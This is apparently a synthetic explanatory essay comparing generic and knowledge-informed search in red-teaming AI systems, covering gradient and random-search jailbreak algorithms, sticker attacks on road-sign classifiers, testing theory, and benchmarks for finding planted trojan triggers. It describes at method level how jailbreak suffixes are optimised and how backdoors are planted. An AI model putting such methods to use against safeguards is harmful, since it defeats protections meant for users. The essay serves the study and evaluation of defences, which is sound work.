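# Task-specific knowledge and generic search in red-teaming AI systems

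## What a red-team search consists of and where knowledge enters it

Red-teaming an AI system means searching for inputs or situations in which it fails, so that its developers learn of the failures before anyone exploits them or encounters them by accident. The large AI companies have written the practice into their safety policies, though CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds that methods vary widely and few standards exist. Some red-teamers type prompts into a chatbot by hand, while others write a program that generates thousands of candidate inputs and keeps those that come closest to causing a failure.

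These programs differ in how much they assume about the system under attack, called the target. A generic search would run unchanged on a different target because it needs only a score or a gradient to follow. A task-specific search uses something the tester knows about this target, its defences or the setting in which people use it. Testers with a limited budget have to decide how much of it to spend on acquiring such knowledge. If a generic search finds nothing, they also have to decide how strongly that suggests the target is safe. Both decisions depend on whether task-specific searches find failures that generic ones miss.

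### The parts of a search

Apart from the target, a search has a set of permitted inputs, an objective (the number to be raised or lowered), a starting point, a rule for proposing the next input, a judge that decides whether an output counts as a failure, and a budget. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides attacks on language software in a similar way. It rebuilds 16 published attacks from interchangeable goals, constraints, transformations and search methods, and shows that many of them share components. TextFooler and DeepWordBug, for instance, both rank the words of a text by importance and alter the important ones first. But TextFooler swaps in words of similar meaning while DeepWordBug scrambles characters, so only TextFooler requires knowledge of English vocabulary.

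Knowledge can enter at any of the parts. Take an image classifier in a car, which must not mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign:

| Part | Generic choice | Choice that uses knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The classifier alone | The car's whole sign-reading system |
| Permitted inputs | Tiny changes to any pixel of a photograph | Stickers on the face of the sign, in printable colours |
| Objective | Any wrong label | The label "speed limit 45", averaged over many distances and angles |
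| Starting point | Random noise | A pattern that fooled a similar classifier |
| Proposal rule | Changes anywhere in the image | Changes where this classifier is most sensitive |
| Judge | Wrong label on one photograph | Wrong sign on the dashboard when the driver has to react |
| Budget | The same number of tries for every pair of signs | More tries for the confusions that cause crashes |

A tester can use the middle column for some rows and the right column for others, so "generic" and "task-specific" are better thought of as two ends of a scale.

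Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, relied heavily on task-specific knowledge. An attacker on a street cannot repaint the background, so the researchers changed only the surface of the road sign, using shapes that resembled graffiti. They penalised colours that a printer reproduces badly and scored each candidate over photographs taken from varying distances and angles. They chose where to put the stickers by running a preliminary search over the whole sign and looking at where its changes clustered. The final black and white stickers produced the chosen wrong label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

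In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks, designed to hide a sign altogether, on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67% compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers. Part of the gap may be due to access, since the team had to compute the stickers on other models, with no guarantee that they would work on the cars. But the cars' systems also retain a detection until the car has passed the sign, so a sticker has to work at every moment when the camera might register the sign. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks by this standard, without changing the stickers, some fell from success rates of roughly 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

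### Three generic searches

**Projected gradient descent** is the usual generic search on images. The tester starts from a photograph *x* with correct label *y* and sets a limit on how far each pixel may change. A loss function *L* gives a number that grows as the classifier, with parameters θ, gets the label more wrong. The program then

1. picks a random starting image within the limit;
2. computes the gradient, which tells it how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel;
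3. moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss;
4. pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the limit, and returns to step 2.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

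where $x^t$ is the image after *t* steps, α the step size, sgn the sign of each component of the gradient, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted changes and Π the operation that pulls the image back inside that set. They restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses lay close together. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and called the method a universal adversary of that class. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use other information, and the experiments could not rule out rare, much worse inputs. The method has nonetheless stayed in use as a yardstick: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

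Text allows no small steps, because a language model reads tokens (words or fragments of words) and a token cannot change by one per cent. **Greedy coordinate gradient**, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced for jailbreaking, gets round this. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. The program adds a string of tokens to the end of such a request and improves the string one token at a time:

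1. For each position in the string, it uses the gradient to rank all possible replacement tokens and shortlists the most promising.
2. It draws a random batch of single-token replacements from the shortlists and runs the model on each, to get the true value of the objective.
3. It keeps the best replacement and starts again.

The gradient is only a rough guide here, and the model runs in step 2 determine the choice. Those runs also take a lot of compute. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual budget as 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, for a string of 20 tokens.

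**Random search** does without gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used it in this form:

1. Add a string of 25 tokens to the request.
2. Change a few neighbouring tokens at a random position.
3. Keep the change if it makes the model more likely to open its reply with a chosen word of agreement; otherwise discard it. Repeat up to 10,000 times.

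Coverage-guided fuzzing, a standard software-testing method, uses a similar loop but keeps a changed input if it makes the program execute code that no earlier input had reached.

### How generic is generic?

None of these algorithms is written for a particular target, but they contain more knowledge than the label "generic" suggests. Both text searches raise the chance that the model starts its reply by agreeing, because people who jailbroke models by hand had noticed that a model that starts this way usually goes on to comply. Zou and colleagues rewarded an opening that both agrees and repeats the request, because a search that rewards only the first word may settle on a string that changes the subject to a joke, which produces a cheerful opening but nothing harmful. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in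 tests of image classifiers, where an attack whose loss function is a poor proxy for success may fail even if the optimiser finds the best possible value.

The proposal rule can also contain task-specific knowledge. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) applied random search to images and tested different design choices. A version that altered scattered pixels independently, from a random start, needed 393 queries on average to fool a standard classifier. The final version, which started from vertical stripes and altered whole squares with one shift per colour channel, needed 73. The team chose squares because such classifiers process images through small square filters, and stripes because they had observed that stripes disturb these networks. The search is therefore tailored to a family of classifiers, though not to any particular one.

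Both versions fooled the classifier on every test image within the limit of 10,000 queries. The scattered-pixel version took a median of 132 queries and the final version took 11, so with a limit of 100 the scattered-pixel version would have failed on more than half the images. The experimenter's choice of limit therefore determines whether this piece of knowledge appears to help the search find more failures or only find them sooner.

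Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, called knowledge of this kind a "prior". They used two: neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and the gradient at one step of an attack resembles the gradient at the step before. With both built in, the search did not succeed within 10,000 queries on 4.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for an earlier method without them.

### Access, and what makes an attack adaptive

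What a tester can see of the target limits which searches are possible at all. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **White-box access:** the tester has the model's parameters and internal states, and can compute gradients.
- **Black-box access with scores:** the tester submits inputs and gets back the probabilities that the model assigns to each label or token.
- **Black-box access to outputs only:** the tester sees the final label or text.

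Projected gradient descent and greedy coordinate gradient require white-box access, while random search needs only scores. Without white-box access, a tester with scores can still estimate a gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time, but Ilyas and colleagues calculate that a single estimate takes 268,204 queries on one common classifier. A tester who sees only outputs can develop an attack on another model and try it on the target, as Wang and colleagues did with the cars.

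Access to a system is different from knowledge of its defences, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone can download a model's parameters and run projected gradient descent on it without reading anything about how its defence works. A tester who sees only a chatbot's replies may still know, from its documentation, exactly which kinds of request its filter checks.

An adaptive attack, as Tramèr and colleagues use the term, is one that its designer built after studying the defence it is meant to break. Such attacks are at the informed end of the scale. All three algorithms above react to the scores they receive, but this does not make them adaptive. Running greedy coordinate gradient with its usual settings against a new defence is a generic test, however many rounds it runs. The same algorithm becomes part of an adaptive attack when the tester rewrites its objective to get past that defence.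 Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion customised their jailbreaks for each model but not for each request. When they hunted for trojans (faults planted in a model behind a secret trigger), they first narrowed the list of tokens that random search could try.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that the judge counts as failures or the share of test cases with at least one failure in a fixed number of attempts. The two rates can be very different. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With a *p* of 1% and 392 attempts, that probability is 98%.

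Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published result in which a new jailbreaking method scored 89% and greedy coordinate gradient scored 31%. The new method got the best of 392 replies to each request, while greedy coordinate gradient got one reply after 500 rounds of optimisation. They also put 160 unaltered requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 fifty times each, at a setting that makes replies highly random, and at least one reply was a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model, and the best had reached 88%, though with a somewhat different judge. Differences in the number of queries can therefore confound comparisons between attacks. So can differences in the hours people spend studying the target to tailor an attack, which a count of queries leaves out.

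The judge is another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* and, following it, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, a test that gibberish passes. Language models make subtler judges, and more than half of the evaluation tools that CSET surveyed use them, but the documentation gave no assurance about their reliability. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors distort the result. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

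$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge recognises and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly counts as failures. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. The same can happen between two attacks on one system, if one of them tends to produce the sort of garbled reply that fools the judge.

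Access is the third thing to hold fixed. If an informed attack with white-box access beats a generic one that uses only the model's outputs, the difference in access may explain the whole gap, rather than anything the informed attacker knew. Few experiments in this field control access, budget and judge at once.

Even a clean comparison of two searches can address either how often each produces a known failure or whether one finds a new kind of failure. Suppose an informed search makes the classifier misread 90 stop signs out of 100 and a generic search manages 60, both by making tiny changes to pixels. The informed search has a higher success rate on a known failure, though the generic one might catch up with a larger budget, as the scattered-pixel search did. But a search confined to tiny pixel changes cannot find a graffiti sticker that fools the classifier, whatever its budget, because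 stickers lie outside its permitted inputs. One sticker that works on a real sign is enough to show that this new kind of failure exists, without measuring a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their demands on measurement. Somebody still has to decide what counts as new, since a sticker that makes the classifier read "stop" as "speed limit 45" and another that makes it read "yield" could be one discovery or two.

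## What theory says about searching with and without prior knowledge

Whether a task-specific search beats a generic one depends on where the target's failures lie, which the tester does not know in advance. Mathematicians and software engineers studied this problem long before people began red-teaming chatbots. Their models are idealised, but they make it possible to calculate how much a guess about the target helps if it is right and hurts if it is wrong.

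### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Even blind guessing does as well as the rest. They assumed that:

- there are finitely many inputs, and each has one of finitely many values, such as a score or simply "fails" or "works";
- the search picks each input using only the inputs it has already tried and their values;
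- repeats of an earlier input do not count as tests;
- performance depends on the values found, and not on computing time;
- the average gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning values to inputs.

Let *f* be one such assignment, in other words one possible target, and let $d_m$ be the list of values that a search has found after *m* tests. For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any list of values,

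$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

A case with three inputs shows why. Each input either fails or works, so there are eight possible targets. Whichever input the tester tries first, it fails on four of them. Of the other four targets, the second test finds a failure on two, the third test finds a failure on one, and the last has no failures. Choosing the second input based on the first result makes no difference, because each untried input fails on exactly half of the targets that fit that result.

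A method that beats random search on some targets must therefore do worse than random search, on average, on the others. Averaged over all possible targets, hill climbing, which moves to the neighbouring input with the highest value, is no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, which moves to the one with the lowest.

This sounds absurd because most of the functions in the average look like noise. In a typical one, a photograph of a stop sign might count as a stop sign and the same photograph with one pixel slightly brighter as a banana. Trained classifiers usually give similar scores to similar images, so hill climbing works on them. Wolpert and Macready accept that nobody faces a flat average in practice. If *P(f)* is the probability that the target is *f*, the chance of getting a particular list of values is

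$$P(d_m \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a)\,P(f)$$

They interpret this sum geometrically, as a measure of how well the algorithm is "aligned" with the targets it is likely to be used on. In this sense, the attack on image classifiers that altered whole squares was better aligned than the version that altered scattered pixels.

Wolpert and Macready also warn that the existence of structure does not by itself justify choosing any particular algorithm. The tester has to know what the structure is and build it into the search. Someone who knows only that a chatbot's failures follow some pattern has no formal reason to prefer one search to another. For the same reason, they distrust comparisons of algorithms on a handful of sample problems, which is how researchers evaluate most attacks on AI systems.

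### What a right guess saves and a wrong one costs

A simple way to build knowledge into a search is to try some inputs more often than others. Suppose the tester draws inputs independently from a probability distribution *q*, and let *A* be the set of inputs that make the system fail. Each draw lands in *A* with probability *q(A)*, so finding the first failure takes 1/*q(A)* draws on average. The number of possible inputs does not matter in itself. If one draw in a hundred causes a failure, the search takes 100 draws on average, even in an enormous space.

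A parser (a program that reads files) might crash only when a four-byte field holds one particular value. The field has 2³² possible values, so uniform guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average, or roughly 16 months at 10 milliseconds per try. A tester who has seen the file format might instead draw from a dictionary of 100 plausible values. If the dictionary contains the right value, the search takes 100 tries on average, or one second. If it doesn't, the search never succeeds, so even a small chance that the value is missing makes the expected number of tries infinite.

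The tester can insure against this by making a share *s* of the draws from the uniform distribution *u* and the rest from *q*. The chance that a draw fails is then

$$s\,u(A) + (1-s)\,q(A) \;\ge\; s\,u(A)$$

so the expected number of draws is at most 1/*s* times what uniform search alone would need. With *s* at 10%, a good dictionary finds the crash in about 111 tries instead of 100, while a useless one raises the cost from 4.3 billion tries to 43 billion. The premium is small, but so is the comfort in this case, since 43 billion tries would take more than 13 years. The bound is worth much more where failures are common. If 1% of all inputs fail, the same mixture needs at most 1,000 tries on average even when the prior is completely wrong.

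When the dictionary is short, trying every entry once and then switching to uniform guessing protects against a bad dictionary with fewer wasted tries than mixing does. A bad 100-entry dictionary wastes only 100 tries. Mixing makes more sense when the informed search has no natural end, such as when a person or a language model keeps writing new jailbreak prompts. Neither method helps with failures outside the space that the uniform search covers. For example, the road-sign stickers fall outside a search over tiny pixel changes.

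### Random testing against partition testing

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about a similar choice, between partition testing and random testing. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into groups, for instance by the feature they use, and tests at least one input from each. A red-teamer who writes five prompts for each of 20 categories of harm is doing this. In random testing, the tester draws inputs from the whole input space without grouping them.

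*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute over random testing to two books. In 1978, Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for the final check of a program. A year later, Myers called it "probably the poorest" method of designing tests. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing on simulated programs. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes their set-up, in which each program had 25 or 50 groups of inputs. Partition testing took one input from each group, and random testing took the same total number from anywhere. Each group had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%.

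Partition testing was surprisingly little better than random testing, and 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the choice of numbers explained the small difference, so they varied the share of faulty groups, the failure rates and the number of tests. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing across these variations. It fell slightly lower, to 77%, when they made groups with high failure rates less likely to receive a random input. Making each group more uniform, which testers had thought was the point of a good partition, made little difference.

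Hamlet and Taylor concluded that a partition helps only by sending more tests to places where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which in effect uses a task-specific prior to concentrate tests on code written by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failures, or code that a designer feels uneasy about.

The formulas are simple enough to check this by hand. If a share θ of all inputs fails, *n* random tests find at least one failure with probability

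$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n$$

If group *i* has failure rate $\theta_i$ and gets $n_i$ of the *n* tests, the probability for partition testing is

$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

Suppose that 1% of inputs fail, that the tester can afford 100 tests, and that one tenth of the input space looks suspicious. If all the failures lie in that tenth, its failure rate is 10%. If none do, the rest of the space has a failure rate of 1.11%. The chances of finding at least one failure are:

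| Allocation of the 100 tests | All failures in the suspected tenth | No failures there |
|---|---|---|
| Random over all inputs | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| 10 in the suspected tenth, 90 elsewhere | 65.1% | 63.4% |
| 50 in the suspected tenth, 50 elsewhere | 99.5% | 42.8% |
| All 100 in the suspected tenth | 99.997% | 0% |

If these are the only two possibilities, an even split beats random testing when the tester is more than about 36% sure of the suspicion. Putting all 100 tests into the suspected tenth beats random testing only when the tester is more than 63% sure. If the suspicion is right, doing so gains only half a percentage point over the even split, because the first 50 informed tests already provide nearly all the benefit of the prior.

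As Chen and colleagues recount, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that partition testing can be better than random testing, equal to it or many times worse, depending on whether it gathers the failures into groups that get enough tests. It is never worse if all groups have the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended this guarantee to groups of any size if each gets tests in proportion to its size.

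The guarantee holds because a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The chance of a miss per test is the arithmetic mean of the program's success rates in each group under random testing, and the geometric mean under proportional partition testing. Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation gives this guarantee for every program, because any other allocation gives some group less than its share of tests, and the failures might all be in that group.

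But this kind of safety brings little benefit. In the example, proportional allocation puts ten tests in the suspected tenth, which raises the chance of success from 63.4% to 65.1% at best. Chen and colleagues report that a refined version of the proportional method beat random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most in an experiment on published programs with planted errors. A tester who wants a large gain from a prior has to accept some risk of doing worse than random testing.

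Gutjahr (1999) argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to partition testing because they treated the failure rates as known. When the rates are uncertain, partition testing with *k* groups can be up to *k* times as likely as random testing to find a failure. For example, a random generator might draw nearly all its prompts from one of 20 categories, and each category might independently have a 1% chance of failing on every prompt. Twenty random prompts would then find a failure about 1% of the time, because nearly all of them land in the big category, while one prompt per category would find a failure 18% of the time. This advantage depends on assuming that small categories are as likely to be faulty as large ones. That assumption is also a prior, though a fairly modest one, because it requires a list of categories but no opinion about which of them is weak.

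### When cheap tests beat well-chosen ones

These comparisons give both methods the same number of tests, but informed tests usually take longer because a person or a program has to analyse the target. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated how much longer they can take before random testing becomes the better choice.

In their model, a program's inputs fall into groups that either fail throughout or work throughout. A random test takes one unit of time and may land in a group that an earlier test has already covered. A systematic test takes *c* units but always lands in a new group, chosen at random. The first goal they consider is to cover groups that together contain a share *x* of all inputs. Random testing starts quickly, since it soon hits the large groups, and then slows down as more and more of its tests are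 repeats. Systematic testing advances at a steady pace. For *x* above about 63%, random testing is expected to get there first if *c* exceeds roughly

$$\frac{1}{e\,x\,(1-x)}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. At 90% coverage the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one has to take less than 41. At 99% the limit is 37. This is an upper bound and a loose one. In simulations with 1,000 groups, the true limit at 99% never exceeded 7. Real systematic methods also lack the model's perfect knowledge of the groups, so they have to be cheaper still.

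Covering most inputs is a poor goal for someone hunting rare failures, however. Böhme and Paul's second bound concerns the number of different errors found within a fixed time *t*. Systematic testing can keep its lead only if

$$c \le \frac{t}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1-(1-q_{\min})^{t}}$$

where *k* is the number of groups and $q_{\min}$ the share of inputs in the smallest faulty group. When that share is tiny, the right-hand side is close to $1/(k\,q_{\min})$, so the rarer the failure, the more a tester can afford to pay for each informed test.

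They apply the same formula to a program with a million execution paths, where only one input in 100 million follows the rarest path. If the goal is to cover as many paths as possible in an hour and each random test takes 10 milliseconds, systematic testing is worth considering as long as each test takes no more than about one second. In a simulation where most groups were very small, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find at least as many errors overall.

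Böhme and Paul therefore suggest starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones when the expected wait for the next new group is longer than a systematic test takes. If all groups are the same size and a systematic test takes five times as long as a random one, the tester switches once random testing has covered 80% of the groups. In their simulations, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both. A tester can estimate when to switch by tracking how quickly the rate of new discoveries is falling.

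Their model counts the effort of using knowledge as part of each test. In red-teaming, much of that effort comes before the first test, when someone reads the documentation or studies the defence. For the four-byte parser, a day spent reading about the file format could replace 16 months of guessing. If 1% of all inputs had made the parser crash, random guessing would have found the first failure in about a second, and the day of reading would have been unnecessary for that purpose.

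### What a gradient adds

Gradient search uses information from near misses that independent draws ignore, and for images the gradient provides a great deal of it. One common classifier takes 268,203 pixel values. Suppose that each has an equally strong effect on the loss and that the attacker can change each by the same small amount. If the attacker moves every value in the direction the gradient indicates, all 268,203 small effects add up. If the attacker chose each direction by coin toss, most of the effects would cancel out. The loss would typically change by only about 518 times a single effect (the square root of 268,203), and it would be as likely to fall as to rise.

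But this information is local, and where the objective is flat, the gradient is zero and gives no direction. The four-byte parser is an extreme case because it rejects every wrong value in the same way, so a search that follows the score can do no better than guess. If the parser checked one byte at a time and the tester could see how many had matched, finding each byte would take 256 guesses on average, and finding the whole value would take 1,024 instead of 4.3 billion. The failure is equally rare in both cases, but the second provides more useful feedback, which a tester who knows how the parser works may be able to obtain.

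An objective can also be misleading, so that improving it moves the search away from the failure, as in the jailbreak search that ends in a joke. Attacks on published defences show that some defences make gradients flat or misleading without removing the failures.

The usual remedy is to restart the search from many random points. Let *B* be the set of starting points from which the search eventually reaches a failure. With independent restarts, the search needs 1/*q(B)* of them on average, the same formula as for plain guessing but with *B* in place of *A*. A useful gradient makes *B* far larger than *A*, so a gradient search can succeed where guessing would take too many tries. If *B* is also tiny, even many random restarts will probably miss it. Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 restarts around an image would have had less than a 10% chance of hitting a set that contained one starting point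 in a million. A tester with some idea of where that set lies can start there and let the gradient guide the rest of the search.

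## Planted faults: tests in which the answer is known

If a search finds five failures in an ordinary classifier, nobody knows how many others it missed. Researchers can solve this problem by planting the faults themselves, as software engineers do with bugs to test their testing tools. They then know what a search should find, so they can count its misses and compare several searches on the same faults. In AI systems the planted fault is usually a trojan, which makes the system misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger.

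### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They trained it further on images of which they had altered or mislabelled a small share, at most one in 1,500 for each trojan. There were four trojans of each type:

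- **Patch trojans** react to a small picture, such as a smiley face or a clownfish, pasted anywhere in the image.
- **Style trojans** react when a program redraws the whole image in a certain texture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- **Natural-feature trojans** react to an ordinary object in the scene. A fork, for instance, makes the classifier label the photograph a cicada.

The patch and style trojans worked on 82 to 100% of test images and the natural-feature trojans on 31 to 43%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

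The team first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the label. They gave these tools images with a patch trigger in plain view, and most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking where it was. Such tools are also useless to a tester who has no image containing the trigger. The main experiment therefore compared nine tools that search for the trigger without any examples of it:

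| Tool | What it searches over | Built-in assumption about the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Pixels under a mask | It is small and sits in one place |
| Adversarial patch | Pixels of a square patch | It works anywhere in many images and has few abrupt changes between pixels |
| Feature visualisation with waves (two versions) | Wave patterns that add up to an image | It strongly activates the output for the wrong label, or inner neurons that feed this output |
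| Feature visualisation with a pattern network (two versions) | Settings of a small network that draws patterns | The same, and it consists of smooth shapes |
| Feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Settings inside an image generator | It looks like something in a photograph |
| SNAFUE | A library of real images | It resembles an image in the library |

Each tool made 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. They showed the results to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all the tools. For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

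The feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE did best, but people using any single tool chose correctly at most 49% of the time. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed evenly among the eight options, only about 42% recognised it. The group that saw all nine tools' images did slightly better than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. All the tools failed on the style trojans. Several of them can only build a patch, which is a poor way to represent a texture that covers the whole image.

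TABOR was among the worst methods, even though its assumption is the most specific to trojans. Its designers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels, and Casper and colleagues reproduced those results before trying it on their own larger triggers. Its failure fits the theory that a search built around a wrong assumption can do worse than one with a vaguer assumption.

The ranking suggests that assuming triggers look like things in photographs helps, although one version of the pattern-network tool was also in the leading group and uses no photographs. People judged the results by trying to recognise an object, and natural-looking images are easier to recognise, so the assumption might have helped the participants without helping the search.

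### Does the generator help the search itself?

*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that adjusts an image generator, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture by passing it through several layers. The program changes the numbers inside one layer, pastes the resulting patch into many photographs at random positions, and follows the gradient towards values that make the classifier give the chosen wrong label. These patches tend to show recognisable parts of objects, whereas changing pixels directly tends to produce noise.

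They compared seven versions of the attack, collecting 250 patches from each and counting only patches that the classifier did not already label as the target category. The version that changed pixels directly, with none of the additions designed to make patches look realistic, fooled the classifier least, so the generator improved the search as well as making its results easier to interpret. Even the pixel version started from a generated image, and the gap might have been larger if its starting point had been completely uninformed.

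The patches also gave people ideas to test. Those that made the classifier mistake bees for flies were full of coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence that the image showed a bee to 97% confidence that it showed a fly.

All this knowledge concerns photographs in general, and the tools would run unchanged on another image classifier. But the experimenters also supplied facts about the target. They gave the wrong label that each trojan produced and, for trojans that worked on only one category of photograph, that category. Without these hints, a tester would have to consider 1,000 possible wrong labels, or nearly a million pairs of true and wrong labels. The 49% is therefore the score for recognising a trigger after the hints have already done much of the narrowing.

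A follow-up contest shows the value of a different kind of knowledge, namely how a clean classifier behaves. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked entrants to beat the 49% and to identify the triggers of four secret natural-feature trojans by any method. A refined version of the generator method set a new record on the original 12 trojans. Of the five entries that guessed the secret triggers, two identified all four, two identified three and SNAFUE identified one. Both entries that identified all four compared the trojaned classifier with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, used a language model to generate words related to each category, then searched for those that affected the trojaned classifier more than the clean one.

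Prototype Generation, one of the entries with three correct answers, is designed to use very weak assumptions about what images look like, yet it beat SNAFUE, which uses the strongest. Four trojans are too few to rank the tools, but the results do not suggest that a natural-image prior always helps. The style trojans remained hard to identify.

### SNAFUE and its control

SNAFUE looks for failures that nobody planted. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, designed it to find pairs of ordinary images that fool a classifier when one is pasted into the other. For example, it found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope makes the classifier see a carton. To turn category A into category B, the program

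1. makes 30 synthetic patches with the generator method and keeps the ten that work best;
2. feeds these patches and a library of roughly a quarter of a million images to the classifier, and records the activations in the last layer before it chooses a label;
3. gives less weight to activations that vary a lot between the patches, and to patches that work poorly;
4. selects the 300 library images whose activations are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any image for which B is already among the classifier's ten likeliest labels;
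5. pastes each of the 300 into photographs of A at random positions and keeps the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in B.

SNAFUE uses the synthetic patches to choose which library images to test, so it does not have to paste every image into every photograph. It cannot find a failure that depends on something absent from the library. The 2022 library included four trojan triggers. If the team used the same library for the 12-trojan benchmark, it already contained some of the triggers SNAFUE was supposed to find.

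SNAFUE's designers knew of nine successful attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, and they first tried to reproduce them all. People had found these attacks by studying a classifier and testing their ideas by hand. SNAFUE found working images for all nine without human help, and in most cases the images showed objects similar to those people had chosen. The nine attacks provide a test with known answers based on natural faults, but the test somewhat favours SNAFUE because three of the attacks came from the generator method it builds on.

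They then paired each of the 1,000 categories with the five that the classifier most often confused it with, and collected ten images for each of the 5,000 pairs. This produced hundreds of weaknesses that are easy to describe in words. Of the 50,000 images, 3,451 (6.9%) produced the intended wrong label at least half the time. For all but one of the pairs, at least one image fooled the classifier on at least one photograph.

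Making the classifier confuse unrelated categories was much harder. The researchers tried to make it mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, since a vision system that overlooks pedestrians could be dangerous. Only one of 1,000 natural images succeeded at least half the time, although the synthetic patches usually did. Using only natural images made the results easier to understand but excluded most of the inputs that worked.

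As a control, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target, B, screened them at the same rate and pasted them into photographs of A. This needs neither synthetic patches nor activation matching, yet its success rate was higher, with 10.4% of the control images working at least half the time, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's.

The two numbers measure different things, however. If someone pastes part of a carton onto an envelope and the classifier answers "carton", it has hardly made a mistake. Step 4 of SNAFUE is meant to exclude such images, so the method searches for failures that are rarer and more informative. The filter lets some through. For example, one set of patches that made the classifier label hippopotamuses as "Indian elephant" showed African elephants. Some of the 6.9% are therefore no more surprising than the control images, and a person has to look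 at the results to tell which.

The control also does not show how much the guidance in steps 1 to 3 contributes. Measuring that would require picking 300 random library images, applying the same filter and sending them through step 5. There is some reason to suspect that the final screening contributes a large part, because the images that SNAFUE found got better as it screened more candidates, while the number of synthetic patches made little difference between 4 and 64. The published results do not show whether four patches already provide all the guidance the search needs or whether many random images would do nearly as well.

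### A contest to find secret strings in language models

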